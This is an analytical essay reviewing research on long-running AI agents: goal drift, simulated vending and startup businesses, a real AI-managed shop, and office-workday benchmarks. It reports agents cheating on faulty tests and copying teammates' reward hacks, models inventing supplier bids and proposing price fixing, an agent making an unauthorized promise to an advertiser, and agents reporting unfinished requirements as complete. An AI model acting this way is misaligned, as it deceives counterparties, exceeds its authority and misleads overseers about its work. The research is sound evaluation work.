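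The models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had failed to switch goals. After a temporary phase of 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. The others typically spent each new budget correctly but kept the old stocks. In a similar run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B called two of its holdings "prime candidates for sale", then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift, but it could also be excessive caution or a misunderstanding of the instructions. GPT-5 mini, for example, recovered fully from the first kind of takeover only when the prompt specified that the budget included money already invested.

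Menon and colleagues also tested whether the newer models resist drift mainly because they put the system prompt above later user messages. They followed the profit instruction with a user message asking for low emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, which had both resisted drift well, obeyed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B obeyed it next most often, despite drifting badly after a takeover. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, although they had resisted drift better than Qwen. Following the system prompt was therefore a poor predictor of resistance to drift, though five models are too few to establish how poor. An agent that obeys a direct request from its user may also reasonably believe that its instructions have changed.

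The takeover results are worrying, but they depend heavily on the setting. Menon and colleagues used a single drifting run for the first experiment, and most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room. The assigned goal there was to put insured patients first whatever their condition, so treating the sickest patients first counted as drift. A drift score measures disobedience to the assigned goal, and disobeying is not always the worse choice.

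### Pressure from code and colleagues

GPT-5 mini was much less reliable in a coding experiment. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming requests in random order and a rule for carrying them out. One rule required fast code that relied on an earlier login check, while comments in the program gave security reasons for checking again. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. It drifted far less when the rule favored security and the comments favored speed.

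Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave up rules that conflicted with privacy or security, but it almost never did so without pressure. Saebo and colleagues attribute the imbalance to values the models learned in training. Grok Code Fast 1 instead abandoned a privacy rule in favor of more useful data. Some of this drift may be a sensible response to the comments. The mildest were tips from another programmer, but the strongest were notices that external auditors had found a critical problem and that the practice must stop immediately. An employee who read such a notice would have good reason to stop and ask which rule applied.

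Agents can also pick up forbidden behavior from teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Working alone, 7% of agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

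Vaid's agents worked on short problems, so the results don't show how long a goal lasts. They do suggest that bad behavior carries over mainly through the conversation history. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Clearing the context also helped in the trading simulation. Compaction can lose constraints, but a fresh start with the goal restated may help an agent that would otherwise imitate its earlier behavior.

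### Whether drift levels off

In *Drift No More?* (2025), Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue that an agent's drift from its goal settles at a limited level rather than growing the longer the agent runs, and that reminders can lower that level. They studied three open models from 2024 in conversations of about eight to ten turns. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while requests for a more personal style became stronger. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard.

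At each turn, they compared the probabilities that the model and GPT-4.1 assigned to possible next words. The difference, D, is zero if the probabilities are identical. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D_next − D = a + b × D

If b is negative, a large difference tends to shrink. The change is zero when D = −a/b, which is called the equilibrium. For Llama 3.1 8B on the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.432, so the equilibrium was about 20.4. With reminders of the original instructions, the equilibrium fell to 17.6.

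The evidence that something pulls a straying model back is weak. Rearranging the equation gives D_next = a + (1 + b) × D. For Llama 3.1 70B, b was −1.049, which makes 1 + b equal to −0.049, so the next difference barely depended on the current one. Random variation around a constant level would produce the same result. For the smaller model with reminders, b was −2.444, which makes 1 + b equal to −1.444. A difference one unit above the equilibrium would then be followed by one 1.44 units below it and another about 2.1 units above it. These swings would keep growing instead of settling, though estimates from eight turns are too noisy to take literally.

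Reminders also had mixed effects. In the customer conversations, they reduced the average difference from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12%, and another model judged the replies to fit the customer's goal better. But on the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

The results can't settle whether agents drift without limit in the trading simulation, because the measurements are so different:

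| | Arike and colleagues; Menon and colleagues | Dongre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Money invested for or against the assigned goal | Difference from GPT-4.1's word probabilities |
| Length | Up to 74 simulated quarters | About 8 to 10 turns |
| Source of conflict | News, emails, a temporary goal or a drifting agent's history | Requests for another style, or none beyond the conversation itself |
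| What a high score means | The agent acts against its goal | The model responds differently from GPT-4.1, for better or worse |

A drift score based on shares of money can't exceed 1, so it also has to level off eventually. GPT-5 mini's rule-breaking leveled off too, but at 100%, and how high the level is matters to an employer.

A more recent test, *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), provides better evidence that agents can stay close to their goal for a long time. The agents build browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls, with several compactions. Goal retention, the extent to which they were still working on the requested game, was between 96% and 100% over full runs. On large games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely in the last quarter of a run, at 91.4%. Nearly all the departures served the goal, and these typically happened because the scope had grown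 since it wrote the plan. No one pressured these agents to change their goal, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments with pressure, but it makes steady drift seem an unlikely explanation for most failures on ordinary long tasks.

### Goal neglect and failing courses in people

Nobody appears to have tested human workers on the trading simulation or any other drift test designed for agents. The closest evidence comes from psychology. In 1996, John Duncan and colleagues had people read letters from one of two streams on a screen until a symbol indicated which stream to read next. Some ignored the symbol even though they understood the rule and could repeat it afterwards, a failure the researchers called goal neglect. It was common among patients with frontal lobe damage and people who scored low on a reasoning test. The agents that identified the right investment goal but kept the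 wrong stocks behaved somewhat similarly.

A repetitive task can make people more likely to neglect the goal. In a 2003 study, Michael Kane and Randall Engle had people name the ink color of printed color words. When the word and the ink usually matched, people could usually answer correctly by just reading the word. Those with low working-memory capacity then made more errors on the occasional mismatch, such as "red" printed in blue. Agents similarly tend to continue a pattern after it has stopped serving the goal, though the cause may be different.

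People also persist with a failing course because they chose it. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw had business students choose which of two parts of a company should get research money, then divide another $20 million between them. Students who heard that the part they had chosen was doing badly gave it about $13 million. Those who had inherited the same failing choice from someone else gave it about $9 million. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. The students presumably still wanted the company to succeed, so this isn't quite goal drift. It is closer to the case of the shop agent that removed nearly all its listings, which also kept its goal while following a bad plan.

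Staw's students were less committed to a bad decision when someone else had made it. Agents don't seem to share this tendency, at least when deciding whether to copy a cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, they copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it appeared as a teammate's work, and in 72 of 84 when the same cheat appeared as their own earlier attempt.

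## Running a simulated business for months

A simulated business tests whether an agent can keep track of its goal, the facts and its plan at the same time. A language model can easily email a supplier, restock a shelf or set the price of a soft drink. Doing these tasks for months is harder because they depend on each other. An order sent on Monday determines what the agent can sell on Friday, and a forgotten delivery leaves the vending machine empty while the fees continue. Since each task is easy, a failure is more likely to come from losing track of the goal, facts or plan than from a lack of skill.

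METR had found that agents gain much less than people from extra time on complex research tasks. Backlund and Petersson built Vending-Bench to find out whether the same was true of simple work.

### A vending machine in early 2025

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with 12 slots. It has tools to search the web, read and send email, and check its money and its stockroom. It instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to do physical work such as filling the machine, collecting cash and changing prices. To buy goods, it finds a wholesaler online and emails an order with quantities, a delivery address and an account number. GPT-4o writes the wholesaler's replies, and the goods arrive a few days later. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer.

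The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs:

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
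|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 80% |
| One person | $844.05 | only one run | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 50% |

The human result comes from one person with no prior knowledge of the task, who played for five hours through a chat interface. The person completed 67 simulated days, while Sonnet kept selling for 102 on average, so part of Sonnet's lead comes from having more time. But Sonnet also sold faster, at roughly 15 items a day while it was active, compared with about five for the person. Sonnet detected that sales rose on certain days of the week, which the person missed.

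The human participant was steadier, at least in this one run, and was still selling at the end. The participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however many times they played, which is plausible but only a guess. The worst of five runs will also tend to look worse than a single run, so the table can't show how much more reliable people are.

### One collapse, in order

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. A supplier had confirmed an order and given an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although deliveries could come later in the day. It told its helper to fill the machine, and the helper reported an error because the goods weren't in the stockroom. The agent could have waited for the delivery notice or checked again in the afternoon.

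Instead, the agent misread the rule that the run would end after ten days of unpaid fees, and thought it would end after ten days without a sale. Although it still had nearly all its money, it concluded that the business was about to fail. It searched for a support team that did not exist, and at message 193 it wrote to an "Executive Team" asking for help. At message 245 it announced that it was closing the business. The simulation kept charging $2 a day, which the agent took for theft, and by message 359 it was reporting the fees to the FBI. At message 391 it refused to continue because "The business is dead". The harness kept prompting it until message 1,076, but it did no more work. It had sold nothing and lost $24 in fees, leaving the $476 shown in the table.

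The agent first made a small error about the state of the task, and simply waiting would have corrected it. Instead, the agent acted on the error and treated the results as further evidence of a crisis. By the end, it had abandoned its goal.

Other models often started with the same mistake about a delivery but then went wrong in different ways. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini wrote the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of calling them. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up early, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, had the machine filled and made some sales.

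### Whether a full context window causes the collapse

Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found only a weak correlation (0.167) between the average day sales stopped and the average day the context window filled. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse than those that could see less.

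This is fairly good evidence that the length of the text alone didn't make agents break down. It doesn't rule out forgetting, since trimming can still remove an important fact weeks later. But the collapse described above had a different cause. The agent misread information it had just received, and the collapse began well before Sonnet's window usually filled.

*YC-Bench* tested the same question more recently. Its agents run a startup and normally see only the latest 20 turns. When they could see 30, GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds rose by 123% and Gemini 3 Flash's by 27%, but GPT-5.4 did worse. All four models tested did worse once the visible history exceeded a certain length. The agents took fewer actions per turn as that history grew, which may have hurt them more than the extra information helped.

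### Vending-Bench 2 and the $63,000 estimate

The models in the original test are long out of date. Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, released Vending-Bench 2 in late 2025. It runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI, the score is the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

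Scores have risen quickly. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro led with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 the following February. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in August. The article describes the simulated year as competitive, which suggests the result comes from Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run rival machines. If so, the result isn't strictly comparable with the earlier scores.

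Epoch AI concludes that even the top models earn only a small fraction of what a skilled person would, because Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000. That would put Opus 5 at 18% of the human level. But nobody earned the $63,000. Andon Labs calculated it from three assumptions:

- The player sells the most profitable product that models had found in the first runs, a family-size bag of Doritos.
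- The player bargains suppliers down to half their price.
- The player works out the best way to stock the machine from the first 60 days of sales.

On these assumptions, the machine would make $206 a day for 302 days, or $62,212 in total, which Andon Labs rounds to $63,000. If the player needed another 60 days to find the best arrangement, the total would drop to about $50,000. An error in the daily profit matters more, since halving that profit would halve the estimate.

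Andon Labs considers its assumptions conservative, and the true limit could be much higher because an agent could sell more valuable goods. But the calculation assumes that the strategy works on all 302 days. A human baseline would have to measure whether a person could keep it up for a year, with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. The only human result on either version is one five-hour run on the original.

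### Why a stronger model earned less

Profit has another weakness as a measure of coherence. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 earned less than the older Claude Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. Fable 5 also finished behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the Arena, although it took first place on Blueprint-Bench, another of the company's tests.

Andon Labs doesn't give a cause. Honesty may be part of it, because an honest agent may pay more for its goods, and Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud. But honesty can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 behaved better in the Arena and still beat Fable 5 there. Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that didn't exist, and it was the only model in the Arena to propose fixing prices.

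Fable 5 may have spent its effort on the wrong things. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, though this could only have mattered in games with other agents. Knowing it was in a simulation may also have affected its results, though this is speculation. In one run, it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real, and an agent that thinks this way might not take the business seriously. More reasoning doesn't reliably help, since Opus 4.8's score jumped when Andon Labs turned its reasoning down from the highest setting.

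A low balance, like other low scores, doesn't prove that an agent was incoherent. A high balance is better evidence of coherence, because it is hard to earn money all year without keeping the machine stocked. But dishonesty can also raise the balance. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers while earning its record balance, which an employer might fire a human buyer for doing.

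Later tests measure more than how much money an agent makes. *AutoVend* (2026) argues that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which simulates a year of online retail, scores six capabilities alongside total assets, and none of the 18 models tested was strong on all seven measures. Fixed rules set what its suppliers charge, and a language model only puts those decisions into words, so an agent can't get a better price by persuading that model to abandon its role.

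### Persistence without profit

In their simulated shop, Shi and colleagues measured persistence separately from money. For every 30-day stretch of the year, they calculated the share of turns in which each participant used at least one of the shop's tools, and took the lowest share as the score. People scored 100%, while agents ranged from 10.6% to 99.4% in the simpler harness and from 17.8% to 66.1% in Hermes. The lowest-scoring agent used a tool in only about six of the 60 turns in its least active 30 days.

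Most of these agents slowed down gradually. In the simpler harness, agents built on Qwen3.7-Max went from acting in 68% of a quarter's turns to acting in 23%. Checks for supplier problems grew from 14% to 34% of their tool calls. The agents still responded when something went wrong, but they made far fewer moves on their own initiative, such as looking for new products or changing prices.

Yet Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes had a persistence score of only 22% and earned more than any other combination. GPT-5.6 Sol in the simpler harness, with a score of 99.4%, earned about two thirds as much. Its detailed results also show that the human participants did not win by making fewer mistakes:

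| | GPT-5.6 Sol, simpler harness | People |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 996 | 9,442 |
| Profit per order | about 38 yuan | about 23 yuan |
| Orders with a problem | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| Fines | 499 yuan | 5,622 yuan |
| Average shop rating | 4.04 | 3.98 |

The people made less on each order and had slightly more problems, but they sold more than nine times as much. As their cash grew, they tried more expensive products and went back to cheaper, faster-selling ones when those did badly. Some agents kept buying in about the same price range all year.

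Shi and colleagues also measured separately how well each shop followed the seasons. They ranked every product by its demand in each month, then compared the products a shop listed that month with its average mix for the year. For example, a shop might sell only fans and hot-water bottles, each of which outranks 90% of the catalogue in its own season and 30% out of season. If the shop switches between them at the right time, it averages 90. If it stocked half of each all year, it would average 60, so its gain from adapting is 30 points. A shop that never changes its products gains nothing on this measure, even if they sell well.

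The average product in the shops run by people outranked 56% of the catalogue in June and more than 80% in December and January. Most agents improved less, or less consistently. Across the 48 runs, agents with larger improvements tended to finish with more money. An agent that keeps restocking summer products in December has failed to change its plan when circumstances changed, though this can be hard to distinguish from poor commercial judgment.

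### Rules written and then broken

*YC-Bench* better separates remembering from acting. The agent starts a company with $200,000 and eight employees, chooses jobs from six clients and has to pay salaries for a year. About a third of the clients are dishonest, and their jobs require at least three times the advertised work. The harness puts the agent's notes back into the prompt on every turn, so the agent always sees them.

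If the employees together complete 30 units of work an hour, they can finish a 900-unit job in 30 hours by all working on it. That is less than four nine-hour working days, so they meet a seven-day deadline. If they divide their time among four such jobs, each takes 120 hours, and the company misses all four deadlines. A single job from a dishonest client would take at least 90 hours, so it would also miss the deadline. Each missed deadline costs the company 35% of the advertised payment.

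The twelve models had three runs each. Four of them illustrate different ways of failing:

| Model | Average final funds | Notes written per 100 turns | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 5.6 | In one run, it accepted a job from a client on its own blacklist |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0.2 | It repeated the same routine and took 12 jobs from dishonest clients |
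| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 4.6 | It wrote good rules and ignored them |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 0.4 | It noted that money was running out but changed nothing |

Sonnet is the clearest case. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote down the correct formula for whether a job could meet its deadline, along with a rule to take one job at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them, and over the whole run it averaged more than seven jobs at once. The rules were in its prompt the entire time and it didn't follow them, so a longer context window or a better memory would not have helped.

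*YC-Bench* reports that note-taking was the strongest predictor of success, but taking more notes did not always lead to better results. Sonnet, for example, wrote notes more often than GLM-5 and still finished with less than GLM-5's $1.21 million. Many agents failed at note-taking itself, since in two thirds of the runs they never recorded a policy of avoiding particular clients. No person has played this simulation. Its baseline is a program that always takes the best-paid job and assigns every employee to it.

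In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a 500-day startup simulation, most leading models also struggled to avoid bankruptcy. The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast customer losses and future cash, so they didn't have to work out the company's position from scratch each time.

### A shop in San Francisco

Agents have also run real shops, with people correcting them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which began in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It announced that it would end its discounts, then resumed them within days. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in offices. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents made all the business decisions, while staff could help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

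Andon Labs' most ambitious experiment is Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco with human employees and a manager called Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. In August 2026, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) reports that Luna had hired the worker itself. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna issued repeated warnings before recommending dismissal, and that people then reviewed the decision and carried it out. But *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written and needed a reminder.

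Pandey also notes that agents have difficulty acting without a direct prompt. Simulations partly hide this problem. The simulated online shop prompts its agent every 12 hours, but nobody messages a manager each time an employee's lateness becomes serious enough to act on. Real customers can also argue with an agent, whereas the buyers in Vending-Bench only follow a formula. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), an earlier vending machine that Andon Labs helped build went bankrupt after reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* talked its agent into giving away the stock.

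The same item, which links to a report by SFGate, reports that in September Andon Market had no customers and was losing money fast. There is no matching shop with a human manager, so nobody can tell how much of the loss comes from Luna's lapses and how much from the location, the goods or the ordinary difficulty of opening a boutique.

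## Handling a full workday and meeting an employer's standard

In most of the simulated businesses, an agent has a single purpose and gets a prompt whenever it is time to act. An office job involves several duties at once, and some come without a prompt. Suppose the purchasing agent is halfway through the month's invoices when a colleague asks it for a laptop by Friday. The company handbook requires a manager's approval for anything over $1,000, and the manager is in meetings until three. The office insurance also runs out on Thursday, which nobody has mentioned because renewing it is part of the purchasing job. Each duty is easy, but the agent has to notice all of them, carry on with the invoices while it waits for approval, and not order the laptop before then, even though the colleague is in a hurry.

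*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) calls this organizational difficulty, which comes from the other people and activities around a task. Technical difficulty is what remains once the agent has the goal, the materials and the authority to act. The paper cites a count in which fewer than a quarter of 522 prominent benchmarks claim to test anything organizational, so high scores on most benchmarks don't show how an agent would handle the laptop and the insurance.

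### A nine-hour day with no mistakes allowed

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) combines these demands in 56 simulated companies. In each one, the agent works a nine-hour day with nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues. The company handbook has 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Routine requests and other events keep arriving while the agent runs a project across several departments. Only colleagues can complete the parts of that project, so the agent has to request those parts, do other work and return to the project later.

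A program checks the business results, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited. A day counts as solved only if the agent completed every required duty and did nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Of the other 16 models, 13 solved fewer than 20%.

An agent can do most of its work well and still score badly on this measure, because risks multiply across the duties of a day as they do across the steps of a task. If mistakes are independent, these are the chances of a day without any:

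| Success on each duty | Day with 5 duties | 10 duties | 20 duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

The same calculation can turn a success rate for full days into one for single duties. With ten duties a day, an agent that solves 69.6% of its days gets each duty right about 96% of the time, and one that solves 20% gets each right about 85% of the time. A 50-point gap between two models in full days solved can therefore come from an 11-point gap in how often they get each duty right.

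These conversions can be far off if mistakes are not independent. Suppose an agent has ten duties a day and gets 90% of its duties right overall. It solves 90% of its days if all its mistakes fall on one day in ten, perhaps because it misread a handbook rule that morning, but it solves none if it makes exactly one mistake every day. ORGWorld's headline scores are therefore consistent with many error rates on individual duties.

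All-or-nothing scoring also gives every mistake the same weight, though an employer would forgive a late reply more easily than an unauthorized payment. Employees make mistakes too, as Panko's research on spreadsheets shows. A human baseline would make Wong's results easier to interpret, but Barres and colleagues compared nine related benchmarks, including ORGWorld, and found none that reported how people scored in the agent's position.

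The number of duties may also affect how well an agent does each one. In Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, agents had a five-hour session to do a set of office tasks, each with 10 to 30 interdependent steps. They completed 16.7% of the tasks when they had 12 at once and 8.7% when they had 46. These are percentages of individual tasks, so the greater chance that at least one will fail can't explain the drop. Lack of time might, since five hours allows 25 minutes per task for 12 tasks but less than seven for 46.

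### Repeating the same day

Barres and colleagues tested each agent three times on each of 100 simulated workdays, which cover 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing. The agent starts with a job title, an email address and a folder of the material a new employee would get, but no assigned task. Some work is already in its inbox, and the rest comes from coworkers played by another language model. These coworkers have their own goals and authority, and they can press the agent for things or refuse its requests. Each turn takes 30 simulated seconds whichever model the agent uses, so a slow model doesn't miss deadlines because of its speed. The agent passes a day only if it passes every check, and a day has between five and six checks on average.

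The best agent, built on GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68.2% of single runs. In three attempts at each day, it solved 84.0% of the days at least once and 50.0% every time, leaving 34% with mixed results and 16% that it never solved. If all the days had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 97% at least once and only 32% every time, so the days evidently differ a lot in difficulty.

More repetitions show a sharper difference between models. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business workflows in areas such as retail, car insurance and IT support:

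| Model | Success on a single run | Success on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

The two models are nine points apart on a single run and 30 points apart when every run has to succeed. An employer who looked only at the first column would badly underestimate the difference. Many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so no error message alerted anyone.

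The 50% figure from CoworkerBench comes from a test that left out the easiest days, so it is not an estimate for an ordinary day at work. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate days, and the researchers kept 100 that at least one of four strong models had failed at least once.

### Promises that belong to someone else

On one of these days, the agent works as a television station's programming director, and a network broadcast takes a local show's time slot. The agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra updated the listings and told the other departments. On two of its three attempts, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager approved it. The advertiser replied as though the slot were available. On one of those attempts, the agent later told the advertiser that no date was confirmed.

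The agent promised something that, by its own later account, nobody had settled, so its actions did not match the state of the task. The advertiser's contract was in its files the whole time, and the agent could have learned from it that it needed approval. On the third attempt, the agent did everything right.

This kind of mistake is common. On average, agents running the 11 models passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organizational ones. They passed 61.3% of the organizational checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence or leaving a decision to the person responsible. When the models had more time to reason, they failed to do something required 30% less often, but failed to hold back only 10% less often. Barres and colleagues also found that Epoch AI's general index of model ability correlated strongly with success on most checks (0.87) but weakly with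 keeping confidences (0.30), so models may not get better at keeping confidences just because they become more capable in other ways.

CoworkerBench is unusual in having a human comparison, in which 54 professionals did the same workdays as the agents. The average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion. The 61.3% therefore doesn't measure the gap between agents and competent people, because people found these situations hard too. But the professionals were newcomers to an invented company. Someone who had worked at the television station for five years would presumably know without looking it up that airtime belongs to the sales manager. Such familiarity is a large part of what an employer pays for.

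### Work that nobody assigns

An agent can fail at a job by overlooking a task, such as dealing with insurance that is about to expire. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could find the work as well as do it. They simulated six months at a company and took 120 tasks from the workdays of 44 employees. For each workday, the agent read the employee's mail, chats, calendar and files, and listed what the employee still had to do. Many messages were distractions, such as requests that someone had already answered or that were meant for a colleague. The agent then carried out each task it had correctly identified. A program compared the company's records before and after, and any task the agent had missed scored zero.

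In one example from the paper, an engineer has to recommend one of several trained models. Run B has the best result, but it used more training data than the others, and the lab has a rule against comparing runs trained on different data. The right choice is Run A. An agent could find and understand the request but still choose Run B because it overlooked the rule.

Overall scores for the 17 models ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1, and stronger models tended to fail later in the job. Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked 60 of the 120 tasks, which accounted for 65% of the credit it lost. It earned only about 28 tasks' worth of credit from the 60 it did find. Models in the middle of the ranking found most of the work but often stopped before finishing it. The strongest models lost most of their credit while carrying out the work, usually in the systems for sales, finance, customer support and personnel,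 where a single wrong entry or a change to an unrelated record fails the task.

Agents that listed few false tasks were not much better at completing the real ones. Noticing a duty and carrying it out seem to be separate abilities, as writing a rule and following it were in *YC-Bench*. AutoBuddy is easier than a real workday in one respect, because each task gets a fresh session with a written brief, so the agent never has to keep a half-finished invoice in its context while it deals with a laptop. The study compares the models only with one another, so it does not estimate how many of the 120 tasks an office worker would have overlooked.

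### Facts spread across files and colleagues

An agent that knows what it has to do still needs the right information, which most benchmarks select for it. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, measured how much this selection helps. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on events at the company, such as auditing a change of supplier. Each expert also picked out the files needed for every task, typically about nine, whereas an employee in some of these jobs could see 775.

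Agents built on Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol did every task under both conditions, for a total of 192 runs. They met 76.7% of the grading criteria when given the experts' selection and 68.0% when given everything the employee could see. Because there were only eight tasks, the uncertainty range for this 8.7-point difference is wide, from 1 to about 16 points.

The drop came almost entirely from evidence the agents never opened:

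| | Experts' selection | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for which the agent read the evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met when it had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

Agents that found the right document did about equally well however many other files surrounded it. With the full set of files, agents read the listed evidence for 72.8% of the criteria and met 84.2% of those, or 61.3% of all criteria. They also met about a quarter of the criteria whose evidence they had not read, which accounts for the other 6.7 points of their 68.0% total. If they had found the evidence 90.4% of the time and otherwise performed the same, they would have met about 78% of the criteria, slightly more than they achieved with the experts' selection.

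The agent never opened the stability report, so it failed to establish the task state, which is different from losing track of it. The score also depends on who prepares the package. Replacing one expert's selection with the other's changed the score on a task by 6.6 points on average, and on one task both selections led to worse work than the full set of files. Human experts wrote the tasks and checked the grading, but agents did all 192 runs, so it isn't known how many of the documents an employee would have found.

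Some of what a worker needs to know isn't in any file. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) simulates a software company where an agent gets a brief description of a programming assignment and has to collect the detailed requirements from workplace records and 26 colleagues. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests their changes were supposed to satisfy, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments.

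Missing information explains only part of this. When Xuan supplied all the requirements at the start, two of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments. They still left something unfinished on almost every assignment.

The agents lost requirements both when asking colleagues about them and when writing the code. In the recorded conversations, an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 directed 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents did not ask again. In *PM-Bench*, too, agents did worst on tasks that required them to go back and check something. Agents also left some requirements out of the code after learning about them, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests.

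### What one employer would accept

Tests in a simulated company can only check for things their designers thought of. Epoch AI avoids this limitation by grading agents by hand on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Results had been worse in an earlier attempt in February, when Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to hand over parts of his job and the AI failed every task.

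The leading average of 65% in October doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, they may earn most of their marks on the easier items. For example, a model could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into an experiment that someone could run. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis, where the assignment was clear, than at work that required picking up a pattern from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style, a kind of standing rule that nobody has written out in full, but it crammed too much information into a graphic. One of Epoch's designers produced a clean, simple chart for the same task.

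The newer models in the November round also fell short of the employee standard on every task. Hong gives GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it did this part of the job, as it was for keeping confidences in CoworkerBench.

Epoch also applied a contractor-level standard, which two of the Claude models met when they analyzed a data center. So a model can be good enough to replace a contractor on a task before it is good enough to replace the colleague who normally does it.

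On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Most of these are failures of judgment, like those METR saw when models designed evaluations, so Epoch's grades are weak evidence about coherence. The grades also reflect the taste and needs of one small research organization, and a company that wanted routine data analysis might find the models good enough much sooner.

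### Recordings of people and agents at work

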